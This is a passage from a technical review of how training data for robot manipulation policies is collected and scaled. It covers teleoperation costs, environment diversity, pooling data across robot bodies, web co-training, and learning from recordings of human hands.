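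Robots can also break or hurt someone. Potter mentions accidents in which operators forgot they were controlling a robot and made a sudden movement it couldn't handle. Collectors therefore have good reason to keep robots away from boiling pans and broken glass, even though a household robot may eventually have to deal with both.

Rare events take a long time to record. Suppose a towel snags on the gripper once in every 1,000 folds. At 72 attempts an hour, an operator would see a snag about every 14 hours, and collecting 50 examples would take about 700 hours. Reviewers might then discard those examples. *RoboPaint*, for example, counted a demonstration as successful only if the operator finished without dropping an object or resetting. Operators can stage failures, but only the ones they think of. The web has an advantage here because people like to write about things that went wrong.

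The number of possible situations is also very large. Nie and colleagues point out that the object's position, the camera angle, the clutter, the material and the robot's body interact. With ten variants of each, there are 100,000 combinations, and one 50-second attempt at each would take nearly 1,400 hours. A policy doesn't need training on every combination, but training that varies one factor at a time may not prepare it for several changing at once.

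Finally, much of the existing data is private. People who write online usually want others to read their work, while a company that has paid for robot recordings may not want to share them with competitors. At the Chinese quote, the Maniformer team's 207,030 hours would have cost about $24 million. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics collected more than 3 million entries in its first four months but made only a little over 300,000 of them public, according to FreshPlaza's *Chinese robotics data centre uses fruit washing tasks to train AI models*. Different companies may therefore be paying to record the same tasks.

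### Why more hours in the same room add little

If an operator folds a towel 1,000 times at the same table, every recording shows that table, and the policy may come to depend on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a real robot, training a policy for each of five tasks on 100 teleoperated episodes from one scene. The policies succeeded in 84 of 100 trials in the training scene, but in 46 with an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured lights.

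Policies trained on the same number of simulated episodes, with realistic images and varied surfaces and lighting, succeeded in 93 trials in the original scene and 87 in the altered one. The variety is the most likely reason they did almost as well in the altered scene, but it may not explain the whole difference between the two groups, because the movements in their datasets also differed.

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had already studied variety more systematically. They recorded people using handheld grippers instead of teleoperating a robot, which made it easier to work in many places. Their two main tasks were pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In the central experiment, they chose 32 environments, put a different object in each and recorded 120 demonstrations per environment. They trained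 policies on subsets of this data and tested each policy in eight new environments with new objects. In total, they collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 robot trials.

Testers gave up to three points for each step of a task, and the researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect score was 1. Write S for the score and N for the number of environments, each with its own object. The results roughly followed a power law,

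1 − S = β × N^(−α),

where β and α are positive constants fitted to the data. Under this law, each doubling of N reduces the remaining gap to a perfect score by the same proportion. Lin and colleagues predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 environments to reach a score of 0.99. Their policy trained on 32 had scored about 0.93. Together these two numbers imply an α of about 0.5, which means that halving the gap takes roughly four times as many environments. The prediction is a long extrapolation, though, because each fitted curve rests on six points and the team did not test it.

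Extra demonstrations in the same environments helped much less. The score levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 environments. Lin and colleagues therefore recommended visiting as many places as possible and recording about 50 demonstrations with a single object in each. In one afternoon, four people using this method collected enough data for two more tasks. In new environments, the robot then folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%.

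The towel task was simple, because the robot only had to bring the left edge over to the right. Lin and colleagues warn that harder tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per environment. Their policies also relied on an image model already trained on a large collection of pictures. When they trained the same model from scratch, the score for pouring water dropped from 0.90 to 0.03.

In *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude that robot learning has not yet shown a scaling law as reliable as those for language and vision. They attribute this largely to the cost of physical data and the limits of simulation. Their conclusion is compatible with the 2024 results because those cover new rooms and objects for one task at a time, but not new tasks.

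The Maniformer team added evidence that a small amount of the right data can matter more than the total. They trained policies, each on 100 episodes, to hand over a test tube and insert it into a rack. When 75 episodes had deliberately shifted joint readings and 25 had accurate ones, success in the precise part of the task was 66.7%, about the same as with 100 accurate episodes. When all 100 had shifted readings, it fell to 26.7%. This is another reason not to judge a dataset by its hours, although the experiment tested a different kind of variety from new rooms and involved only 30 trials per policy.

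In teleoperation, adding variety also takes more time than recording the demonstrations. At 54 usable episodes an hour, recording 50 demonstrations in each of 1,191 places would take about 1,100 operator-hours. If moving and setting up the robot took four hours per place, that would add nearly 4,800 operator-hours.

### The teleoperation centres

*Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019) describes how 54 people steered robots remotely and collected 111 hours of data in a week, the largest dataset of its kind at the time. The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan now produces almost as much in a day.

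Emirates247 reported in March 2026 that the Wuhan centre had 70 trainers working eight-hour shifts with 46 robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms. The centre's programme manager said it produced about 100 usable hours of data a day. If all 70 trainers work every day, they work 560 hours to produce those 100 hours, or about 11 minutes of data per hour of work. The worked example above used 18 minutes, which may be too high for a large centre.

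The Wuhan facility cost 200 million yuan ($29 million). Spread over five years of 300 working days each, that is about $193 per usable hour before wages. That exceeds the entire quote of $117, which suggests that some centres could not cover their costs at that price without public money. The Wuhan centre is state-funded, like dozens of others in China.

China's largest humanoid robot training centre is in Beijing's Shijingshan district, where 100 robots started work in October 2025. In People's Daily's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum*, an engineer at Leju Robotics says that each robot can generate about four hours of data a day, and that all 100 together can produce 12,000 two-minute recordings. That would be 400 hours a day, but the figure is a stated capacity, not an audited output.

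The Beijing Innovation Center has more than 150 robots and had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data by September 2026, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026). The same article reports that more than 70 such centres were operating in China at the end of June. The Standard had counted at least 30 at the end of 2025, although the two counts may use different definitions.

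If 70 centres each matched Wuhan's 100 hours a day for 300 days a year, they would record 2.1 million hours of data annually, or about 240 years' worth. At that rate, collecting 90,000 years of data would take about 375 years, compared with 7,900 years at Scale AI's reported pace.

How much these recordings will help depends on how varied they are. At the Beijing Innovation Center, operators record one fruit-washing sequence 500 times. If the task behaves like the ones that Lin and colleagues studied, and the setting stays the same, about 450 of those recordings add little. Robot makers have complained to Yicai Global that the data they buy is inconsistent in quality and that collection centres lack the complexity of real workplaces (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026).

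Centres can rearrange their rooms and change the objects in them, which should help. But the Beijing centre has only about 30 mock settings for homes, shops, factories and medical work, while Lin and colleagues used 32 environments for a single task.

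## Pooling data across robots and borrowing from web-trained models

The 2,000 hours in Open X-Embodiment came from 22 kinds of robot, or about 90 hours each on average. This division matters because a recording from one robot can't train every other robot. Different language models, by contrast, can train on the same text. Two developers may split "fold the towel in half" into different tokens, but the words mean the same thing in both training sets.

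A joint command has no such common meaning. "Turn the fourth joint to 45 degrees" may bend the elbow of one arm and twist the forearm of another. Even if the fourth joint is the elbow on both, the hands end up in different places when the arms differ in length. *Being-H0.5* compares the motor commands of different robots to separate languages. The problem is, if anything, worse for robots, because most sentences can be translated, but some movements of a five-fingered hand have no equivalent on a two-finger gripper.

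Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) report in *LAP* that current vision-language-action models rarely work on a new robot without further training, even when only the gripper or the position of the wrist camera has changed. They add that data from varied robot bodies is harder to collect than data from varied places, because it depends on which machines are available.

### One grasp on two robots

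Suppose two labs each record a robot taking two seconds to pick up the same mug. One lab uses a seven-joint arm with a two-finger gripper. The other uses a humanoid's right arm, which also has seven joints but ends in a hand with six finger motors.

| | Arm with gripper | Humanoid arm and hand |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per command | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 + 6 = 13 |
| Commands per second | 15 | 50 |
| Numbers for the whole grasp | 240 | 1,300 |
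| Cameras | two beside the table, one on the wrist | one in the head |

Lining up the two recordings column by column would mix unrelated quantities. The eighth number closes the gripper on one robot and might bend the thumb on the other. A chunk of 16 commands covers about 1.1 seconds of the gripper's movement but only a third of a second of the humanoid's. In the camera images, the mug grows to fill the view from the gripper's wrist but disappears behind the fingers in the view from the humanoid's head.

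*Being-H0.5* warns that pooling such recordings without conversion often leads to negative transfer, meaning that the extra data makes the policy worse.

### Making the recordings compatible

The most common remedy is a shared action format that describes where the gripper or hand should go without specifying joint angles. Three numbers give its position, three give its orientation, and a seventh gives how far it is open. Software on each robot then calculates joint angles that would put the hand there. Both mug recordings shrink to seven numbers per command, and the labs can resample them to the same rate. But a single number now replaces the commands for the humanoid's six finger motors, so the recording no longer shows which fingers went through the handle.

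Padding keeps all the original numbers and adds five zeros to the end of the gripper's eight-number command. Training ignores the error on those five. The commands are now equally long, but the eighth number still describes a gripper in one recording and a thumb in the other. *Being-H0.5* therefore uses each position in the command for the same kind of physical movement on every robot.

A policy can also have a separate output head for each body. A head is a small network at the end of a larger shared one. Song and colleagues describe HPT, a model with separate input and output parts for each robot around a shared trunk. In the mug example, the trunk could learn when to close the hand, while one head produced eight numbers and the other thirteen. A third robot would need its own recorded data to train a new head. *Being-H0.5* also objects that separate heads avoid the mismatch between bodies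 without resolving it.

Even with a shared format, the labs may measure positions from different points. If the mug stands 40 centimetres in front of the arm's base and 60 centimetres in front of the humanoid's chest, the recorded final positions differ by 20 centimetres. Relative hand poses remove that difference by describing each movement from the hand's current position. Both recordings might then end with "8 centimetres forward, 2 down". According to *WLA³* (2026), Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 uses relative hand movements, and a model called Qwen-RobotManip measures them from the camera's viewpoint.

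Hand poses can carry over well between similar arms. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) trained a policy on data from a six-joint UR3 arm and ran it on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. Average success over six tasks was 63.9% on the original arm and 62.2% on the new one. The scenes stayed the same and the policy used no external cameras, so less changed than usually would between two labs.

Dexterous hands need a more detailed representation, because one number can't describe the positions of their fingers. *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduced a learned representation shared by several hands with different numbers of joints. Policies that used it did better than policies trained on the raw commands. They could also perform some tasks with a particular hand when the training data had no demonstrations of that hand doing those tasks.

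### The Open X-Embodiment experiments

In *Open X-Embodiment*, the first large test of pooling, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 labs, using the seven-number format for actions. They rescaled each dataset's actions to a common range and chose one camera view from each. They did not align the directions in which the labs measured movement, and a number could still stand for a position, a change in position or a speed. The same seven numbers could therefore move two robots very differently.

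The collection was still growing, so the experiments used data from only nine kinds of robot arm. O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing policies on the pooled data: RT-1, a small network with 35 million parameters, and RT-2, a vision-language-action model with up to 55 billion. They called the pooled versions RT-1-X and RT-2-X and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

Pooling helped most where a lab had little data. On five small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded 50% more often on average than the policies the labs had developed for their own data. It beat RT-1 models trained separately on each dataset by about the same margin. RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same architecture, so that gain probably came from the other robots' data.

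On robots that already had large datasets, the small model got worse:

| Test | RT-1, one robot's data | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled and web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1 was too small to fit data from so many robots at once. RT-2-X did better, but comparing it with RT-1 can't establish that pooling robot data was the reason, because RT-2-X was also trained on web data and had about 1,600 times as many parameters.

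A comparison between RT-2 and RT-2-X at the same size is more informative. The researchers tested Google's robot on skills and objects that were missing from its own data but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded on the WidowX arm. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of these trials and RT-2-X in 75.8%. When they left Bridge out of the pool, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on the WidowX recordings. But pooling made almost no difference with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%.

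The researchers didn't test robots that were absent from the training data or robots with very different sensors and motors. They also had no rule for predicting when pooling data would help.

### Cross-embodiment results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer models can let a robot do a task that only other robots had demonstrated. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested this with three robots. Models trained on a single robot did poorly. Adding the other robots' data and using a training method called Motion Transfer significantly improved both partial progress and task completion. The benefit depended on how much data the target robot already had. A two-armed Franka with a moderate amount gained from the other robots' data.

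*Being-H0.5* ran one set of parameters on five robots, including two humanoids and a small hobby arm. The model sometimes completed a task on a robot with no training data for that task, but the paper claims only a success rate above zero.

The most impressive transfer of a dexterous skill comes from Physical Intelligence. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that a robot folded a T-shirt although none of the training data from that robot included laundry, and that it matched expert operators who were steering the robot through the task for the first time. First attempts are fairly easy to match, because operators get much faster with practice, as those in the Maniformer tests did.

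The π0.7 result also doesn't isolate the value of pooled robot data, because the model trained on human video, web data and robot failures as well. To stop it from averaging good and bad attempts, the team labelled episodes with their speed, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes. When the robot runs, the operator can request fast, high-quality behaviour without mistakes.

Transfer to a robot absent from the training data is harder. Zha and colleagues found that sharing the hand-pose format was not enough, so they also described movements in words. Their software adds up the hand's movement over a chunk and writes a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm". The vision-language part of the policy learns to predict these phrases, which resemble the text it was already trained on. A smaller network learns the exact movements and controls the robot 25 times a second.

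They tested the policy, LAP-3B, on three unfamiliar single-arm robots, with two tasks per robot and 20 trials per task. It succeeded in more than half the trials on average. All the publicly available models they tried scored zero, including a version of π0.5 that did about as well as LAP-3B on the DROID robot it had trained on. The researchers also trained models with the same architecture and data but different action formats, and the best of these succeeded about half as often as LAP-3B, so the wording of the actions probably mattered. But the tasks were simple, such as putting a towel in a basket. To teach the policy to fold the towel first, they still collected demonstrations on the robot.

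Pooling can reduce the number of demonstrations a new robot needs. LAP-3B reached about 50% progress on hanging a roll of tape with 20 demonstrations, while the comparison models needed about 2.5 times as many to do the same. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model pretrained on Franka and AgileX arms learned simulated tasks on the GR-1 humanoid from a better starting point, even though its pretraining included no GR-1 recordings.

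Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* that significant transfer between robots is "often still challenging". They found that training a policy to use traces of the hand's path can help, because a path looks similar on different robots. These traces and similar cues improved real robots' task progress by 28% after pretraining on simulated data, and they were generally more useful with larger pretraining datasets.

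### What a policy inherits from the web

A vision-language-action model trained on web data can already connect a picture of a mug with the word "mug". If it recognises many kinds of mug, a movement it learned from robot demonstrations may also work for mugs that weren't in those demonstrations.

An early demonstration, *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), wrote each robot action as a string of eight whole numbers. Six describe the hand's movement and rotation, one describes the gripper, and one indicates whether to stop. The range of each of the first seven is divided into 256 equal steps, so if the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way, one step would be about 0.8 millimetres. In training, the model is asked what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and the string of numbers is the answer. The model can therefore learn actions with the same next-token error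 that it uses for text.

The robot data came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. During training, the researchers mixed it with the original web data, which made up between a third and a half of the examples. This kept the model from forgetting what it had learned from the web.

On familiar tasks, the two versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time, about the same as RT-1's 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions averaged 62%, compared with 32% for RT-1. On tests that required knowledge missing from the robot data, the better version succeeded 60% of the time and RT-1 17%. One of these tests was to move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, which the model could do because it had learned what she looks like from web data and how to move a can from robot data.

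Further tests show how much of this came from the web. A five-billion-parameter version averaged 9% on the unfamiliar conditions when trained from scratch. Starting from web-trained parameters raised this to 42%, and keeping web data in the training data raised it to 44%. For the 55-billion-parameter version, keeping the web data raised the average more, from 52% to 63%.

Brohan and colleagues reported that training on web data gave RT-2 no new movements. The robot still couldn't wipe with a towel or fold one, because its demonstrations didn't include either movement.

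### Training on robots and web data together

RT-2 left open which additional data helps most, and at what stage of training. Lin, Arora and colleagues answered this with a much larger experiment in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. Co-training means learning from the target robot's data together with data from other sources.

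Their target robot data consisted of 523 hours covering 403 tasks, mostly on real robots. To this they added five kinds of material:

- 50 million examples of pictures with text, such as questions about where objects are;
- written descriptions of the robot's movements;
- 1,150 hours from other robots, selected from Open X-Embodiment;
- 2,271 hours of human video, turned into movement codes or written descriptions;
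- the robot's own actions, compressed into tokens.

For each kind of extra data, they compared training on everything at once, using the extra data only in a first phase, and using it in both phases. In total, they trained 89 policies and ran 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones.

Data from other robots, pictures with text, and written descriptions of robot movements and of human video all helped the policies cope with changed lighting and textures, attempt new tasks and follow instructions. None of these additions significantly changed performance on familiar tasks under normal conditions. That agrees with the 2023 results, in which neither pooling nor web training helped Google's robot with tasks it already knew.

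Recordings from other robots worked best in the first training phase, probably because the policy later has to specialise in its own robot's body. Pictures with text helped in both phases, and dropping them seems to let the model forget objects that the robot data lacks. Sources that combined pictures with varied language gave the largest gains overall, ahead of recordings from other robots. Compressed action tokens gave no significant benefit, and one type worsened performance on new tasks.

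Some gains from co-training may come only from extra computation. Lin, Arora and colleagues suspected that this explained the gains from movement codes taken from human video, and those gains disappeared when the comparison policy had more data and computation. Extra computation is less likely to explain the gains from web data, which also appeared when all training happened in a single phase.

Combining everything that worked raised the success rate on new simulated tasks to 72.6%, a 36.4% improvement over training on the target robot alone. The combined model then trained on 200 demonstrations for each of three long tasks, such as packing items into a string bag. It completed 90.2% of the work on average, 22.8% better than a model pretrained only on the target robot's data, which often failed to line up a cap with its bottle. Web data and other robots' recordings can make demonstrations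 of precise work more useful, but the model still needed demonstrations on its own robot.

### Contact, force and consequences

Web text and images have no action labels. They also contain no sensor readings that change over time and no interaction with the physical world, as Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models in Robotics*. RT-2's failures illustrate the result. In one test, it moved correctly to a pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table. In another, it pushed a banana at a point too far from the centre of mass to control it. Brohan and colleagues suggest that more varied recordings of robots pushing things might help.

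Pooled robot data shows what happens after a push, but the seven-number format doesn't include force. The RT-X policies received only images and an instruction, so they couldn't have used force readings even if a lab had recorded them. A policy that copied only the path of the hand would also miss that the same path can produce different forces on different arms. In the Maniformer team's door test, the peak force was much higher with the rigid arm than with the yielding one.

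Other robots' demonstrations also can't cover the situations that a policy's own mistakes create. Ai and colleagues partly addressed this by training π0.7 on recordings of robots running earlier policies, including failures. But they had to run robots to get those recordings, and people then had to mark the mistakes.

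## Recording people instead of robots

Pooled data and web training make robot recordings more useful, but someone still has to run a robot to get them. Companies have started recording people instead, since people use their hands all day and no robot is needed. In *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) describes recording people with wearable equipment as the fastest-growing way to collect data in 2025 and 2026. Generalist, a robotics company, reported 270,000 hours of training data in November 2025 and more than 500,000 the following April.

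Recordings of people come from three main sources. Ordinary internet video shows them from wherever the camera happened to be. Egocentric video, usually from a head-mounted camera, shows the task from the viewpoint of the person doing it. In handheld-gripper recordings, the person does the task with a copy of a robot's gripper, which also records its own movement and how far its jaws are open.

| | Internet video | Egocentric video | Handheld-gripper recording |
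|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | anywhere | on the head, sometimes also on the wrists | on the gripper, often also on the head |
| Hand movement | estimated from the picture | estimated, or measured by a headset or gloves | measured by tracking the gripper |
| Grip | estimated, if at all | estimated, or measured by gloves | measured as the opening of the jaws |
| Match with a two-finger robot | poor | poor | close |
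| Large collection | 2 million hours (Liber-0) | over 1 million hours (Dyna) | over 500,000 hours (Generalist) |

Generalist's devices are pincers that people wear on their hands, so they record much the same things as a handheld gripper.

### From a recording to a training example

Software that turns an internet clip of someone folding a towel into robot data first estimates the pose of each hand in three dimensions. It works from a flat picture, in which a small hand nearby can look the same as a large one further away. Pei notes that the estimated position tends to drift, so engineers usually correct it by also reconstructing the scene and the camera's path. A cut in the video or a hand hidden under the towel can interrupt the tracking altogether.

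Egocentric video keeps the hands in view more often, but the camera moves with the head. If the person rests a hand on the towel and leans 10 centimetres closer, the hand appears to move 10 centimetres towards the camera. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) software estimates the camera's path from how the background shifts, then corrects for it so that the hand is correctly recorded as still.

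Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used this method on 20,854 hours of video. For each frame, they estimated 21 points on each hand. Write Wₜ for the position and orientation of the wrist at time t, and W₀ for its pose at the start of a chunk of actions. The action label for the arm is then

ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹Wₜ,

which is the wrist's movement from its starting pose, the same kind of relative hand pose that helps researchers pool data from different robots.

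Finger movements need another step, called retargeting. Software searches for the joint angles that bring a robot hand closest to the person's pose without exceeding its joint limits. Zheng and colleagues retargeted the recordings to a robot hand with 22 independently controlled joints. When they pretrained on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

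Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a simpler conversion because their robots had two-finger grippers. They calculated the pose of an imaginary gripper from points on the person's palm, middle finger and ring finger. But they found it hard to estimate how far a hand was open while it held something, so the policy learned only from robot data when to open and close its gripper.

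Some teams also edit the pictures to replace the person's hand with a robot's, then correct the movement in a simulator. Pei cites a test of one such system, EgoEngine, in which training directly on human video gave a 3% success rate. Adding a component for actions raised it to 43%, and the full process reached 51%.

A handheld gripper avoids most of this estimation. It tracks its own path and measures the opening of its jaws, and the action label is where it went next. One conversion remains, described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the technical report on a model that the electronics company Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours of such recordings. The researchers gave every gripper the same axes, so that moving forward produces the same numbers on a handheld device and on a robot.

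The recordings also need descriptions, and at this scale people can't write them all. Xiaomi's software cut each recording into clips of equal length. A vision-language model then described how the grippers and objects changed during each clip, for example that the right gripper had lifted the near edge of a towel. The model labelled all 100,000 hours in about two weeks, or roughly 300 hours of recordings every hour. People rarely phrase instructions like these descriptions, so for post-training Xiaomi added over 1,000 hours in which human annotators had marked the steps and written ordinary instructions. It also removed stretches of the post-training data in which nothing happened.

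### Results from egocentric video

*EgoScale* tested whether more hours of egocentric video lead to better robots. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most such models train on, ran the project with researchers from two American universities. The video covered 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks in places such as shops, repair businesses, kitchens and homes. It included the 829 hours of *EgoDex* (2025), recorded with an Apple headset that tracked fingers more accurately than was possible with the other footage.

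Zheng and colleagues pretrained versions of a model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings of people. They then post-trained each version on teleoperated demonstrations of tasks such as sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe, with 100 demonstrations for most tasks. Average task completion, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of pretraining to 0.71 after 20,000, with no sign of levelling off.

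They also measured L, the squared error in predicting hand movements in human video that the model hadn't seen. It followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D),

where the paper defines D as the number of hours. That can't be quite right, because L would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. It then gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling removes about 0.002. The line fits the five measurements almost perfectly, but it can't continue indefinitely. It would reach zero at about 3 million hours.

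Larger portions of the video presumably also contained more places and tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from more hours or more variety. Lin and colleagues' tests with handheld grippers suggest that variety mattered a good deal.

The best policies in *EgoScale* had an extra stage of training between pretraining on human video and training on the final task. The data for this stage came from people and a robot doing similar tabletop tasks in front of cameras in matching positions. The same equipment tracked the people's hands and steered the robot's. The data covered 344 tasks but included only about 50 hours from people and 4 hours from the robot. Together, pretraining on human video and this extra stage improved average success by 54% over a model without pretraining.

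The matched stage also allowed a robot to learn from very few demonstrations of its own. After one robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations, it folded shirts with a success rate of 88%. For unscrewing bottle caps, the success rate was 55% after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each of three bottles. Models without either the large-scale video or the matched stage failed. Zheng and colleagues call this one-shot learning, although it also required the human demonstrations.

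Nvidia used the same video to pretrain GR00T N1.7, whose predecessor had learned from a few thousand hours of teleoperation. Nvidia (2026) calls the *EgoScale* result the first scaling law for robot dexterity. Anyone can download and test GR00T N1.7, but the evidence for the scaling law in Nvidia's announcement of the model is the *EgoScale* experiment itself.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked what a policy needs before it can benefit from human video. They recorded only 14 hours of video, in which people repeated a few tasks and kept their hands in view. Each task included something missing from the robot data, such as a new home or a new rule. They then post-trained π0.5 on an even mix of this video and robot data from the most similar tasks.

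| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | the home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg test is the easiest to interpret. The robot already knew how to pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it learned the rule for which carton to use from the video. Without the video, it chose between the two cartons at random.

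Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with less varied pretraining on robot data. With no such pretraining, or with a quarter of the variety, human video didn't help. The policies began to benefit clearly at three-quarters, and benefited most when the pretraining also included other kinds of robot. For the dresser, adding human video to a weakly pretrained policy may have made it worse. With less varied pretraining, the model represented human and robot recordings quite differently. These representations became more alike as the variety increased, which may be why the policy could learn from both.

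This seems to conflict with *EgoScale*, where human video helped before the model had seen any robot data, but the difference may come from the amount and timing of the video. *EgoScale* started with more than 20,000 hours of human video, while Kareer and colleagues added 14 hours at the end. Varied human recordings might therefore replace some of the varied robot recordings, but neither study tested this directly.

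Kareer and colleagues also compared human video with recordings from the robot itself. The two were about equally useful for the egg and dresser tasks. For clearing a table, the robot scored 65% with its own data and 25% with human data. Recordings from a different robot arm helped about as much as the human video, so robots may learn roughly as well from people as from another kind of robot.

The largest claim for egocentric video comes from Dyna Robotics, which announced that it had pretrained a model called DYNA-2 on more than a million hours. DYNA-2 predicts future video and actions together, so its pretraining can use footage without action labels. (*DreamDojo* (2026) used 44,000 hours of egocentric video for a related purpose, to train a model that simulates the results of actions.)

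According to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna trained versions of a model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video, then post-trained them with robot data. Their average scores on 14 tasks were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%. A thousand times as much video added 33 percentage points, an average of 11 for each tenfold increase.

One task, turning the key of a lockbox, went from 0% at 100,000 hours to 90% at a million. If it was one of the 14 and the overall score is a simple average, it accounts for 6.4 of the last 8 points, and the other tasks barely improved. Dyna measured these results itself, and nobody has replicated them.

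### Results from grippers worn or held in the hand

Generalist published its first scaling results in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025). The 270,000 hours behind GEN-0 came from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then post-trained each one on 16 groups of tasks. More pretraining reduced the prediction error in all 16. The error followed a power law,

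L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the number of trajectories in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each group of tasks. Doubling D multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would reduce the error by about 7%, and halving it would take 1,024 times as much data.

L measures how closely the model predicts the next action, so the law doesn't forecast how often a robot will succeed. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and success rose with more pretraining. But its best policies, which reached up to 99% on some tasks, were also trained on over 550 hours of task-specific data. A model with one billion parameters soon stopped learning from additional data, while those with six and seven billion kept improving.

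Generalist also concludes in the announcement that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. It compared eight pretraining datasets from outside suppliers. In some, people recorded specific tasks, while in others they could do whatever they liked. On tests of dexterity, the highest prediction error was less than 5% above the lowest. Combining two datasets from one supplier gave a higher error than either did alone, though it improved a second measure of the model's predictions. This suggests that adding data doesn't always help. But the published comparison doesn't list the datasets' sizes, so readers can't use it to weigh quality against volume.

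Generalist followed GEN-0 with GEN-1 in April 2026. By then its dataset exceeded half a million hours, and the company says neither model's pretraining included robot data. Generalist then adapted GEN-1 to each task with about an hour of robot data. GEN-1's success rate averaged 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

These averages match the three tasks with published comparisons (folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners). The rise from 19% to 64% is the better evidence for human recordings, because those figures compare GEN-0 without and with pretraining. GEN-1's further gain could also have come from more computing power, new training methods or reinforcement learning. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

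Xiaomi ran a scaling test to measure the effect of handheld-gripper data, using about 20,000 of its 100,000 hours because its computing power was limited. It post-trained every version of the model on robot data in the same way, then tested each one on four household tasks. The robot data included these tasks, but not the rooms or objects used in the tests.

| Handheld-gripper data in pretraining | Success |
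|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours raised success by 27 percentage points and the next 17,500 raised it by 22, so more data still helped, but each hour added less. Doubling the model from 5 billion to 10 billion parameters raised success by only another 4 points.

Xiaomi's model still depended on a large amount of robot data. The full post-training set had about 10,000 hours, including over 7,200 from the company's own robots in homes. At the Chinese quote of $117 an hour, those 7,200 hours would cost about $840,000.

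This preparation made new tasks easier to learn. Given a total of 36 hours of demonstrations of four new tasks, such as refilling a printer, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5. With four times as many demonstrations, the success rates rose to 85% and 53%. Each model had only 10 trials per task, so small differences between the scores could be due to chance. On the printer task, for example, Xiaomi's model went from 7 successes to 6 as the data increased.

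*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026), a summary on the company's website, links to the model and its code, so others can test the model independently. Nobody has yet replicated the scaling results from Xiaomi or Generalist.

### Which kind of recording is worth most

These projects used different robots and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the sources. *LaST-HD* (2026) made a small but more direct comparison by training one model in the same way on different recordings. Across three tests of generalisation, the model scored 73% with 60 demonstrations from sensor gloves, 65% with handheld-gripper data, and 63% with video of bare hands. In the time it took to record 60 demonstrations by hand, the researchers could record only 12 by teleoperating a robot, and training on those gave about 60%. With 60 robot demonstrations, the model scored about the same as it did with the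 glove data.

In Liber-0, a commercial project that Pei describes, a model pretrained on 10,000 hours of glove recordings did better than one pretrained on 2 million hours of internet video, after both had identical post-training. Accurate data on hand movements apparently helped more than having 200 times as much footage. Liber-0's developers reported this in a blog post and didn't publish their code, so it's another company claim that needs checking.

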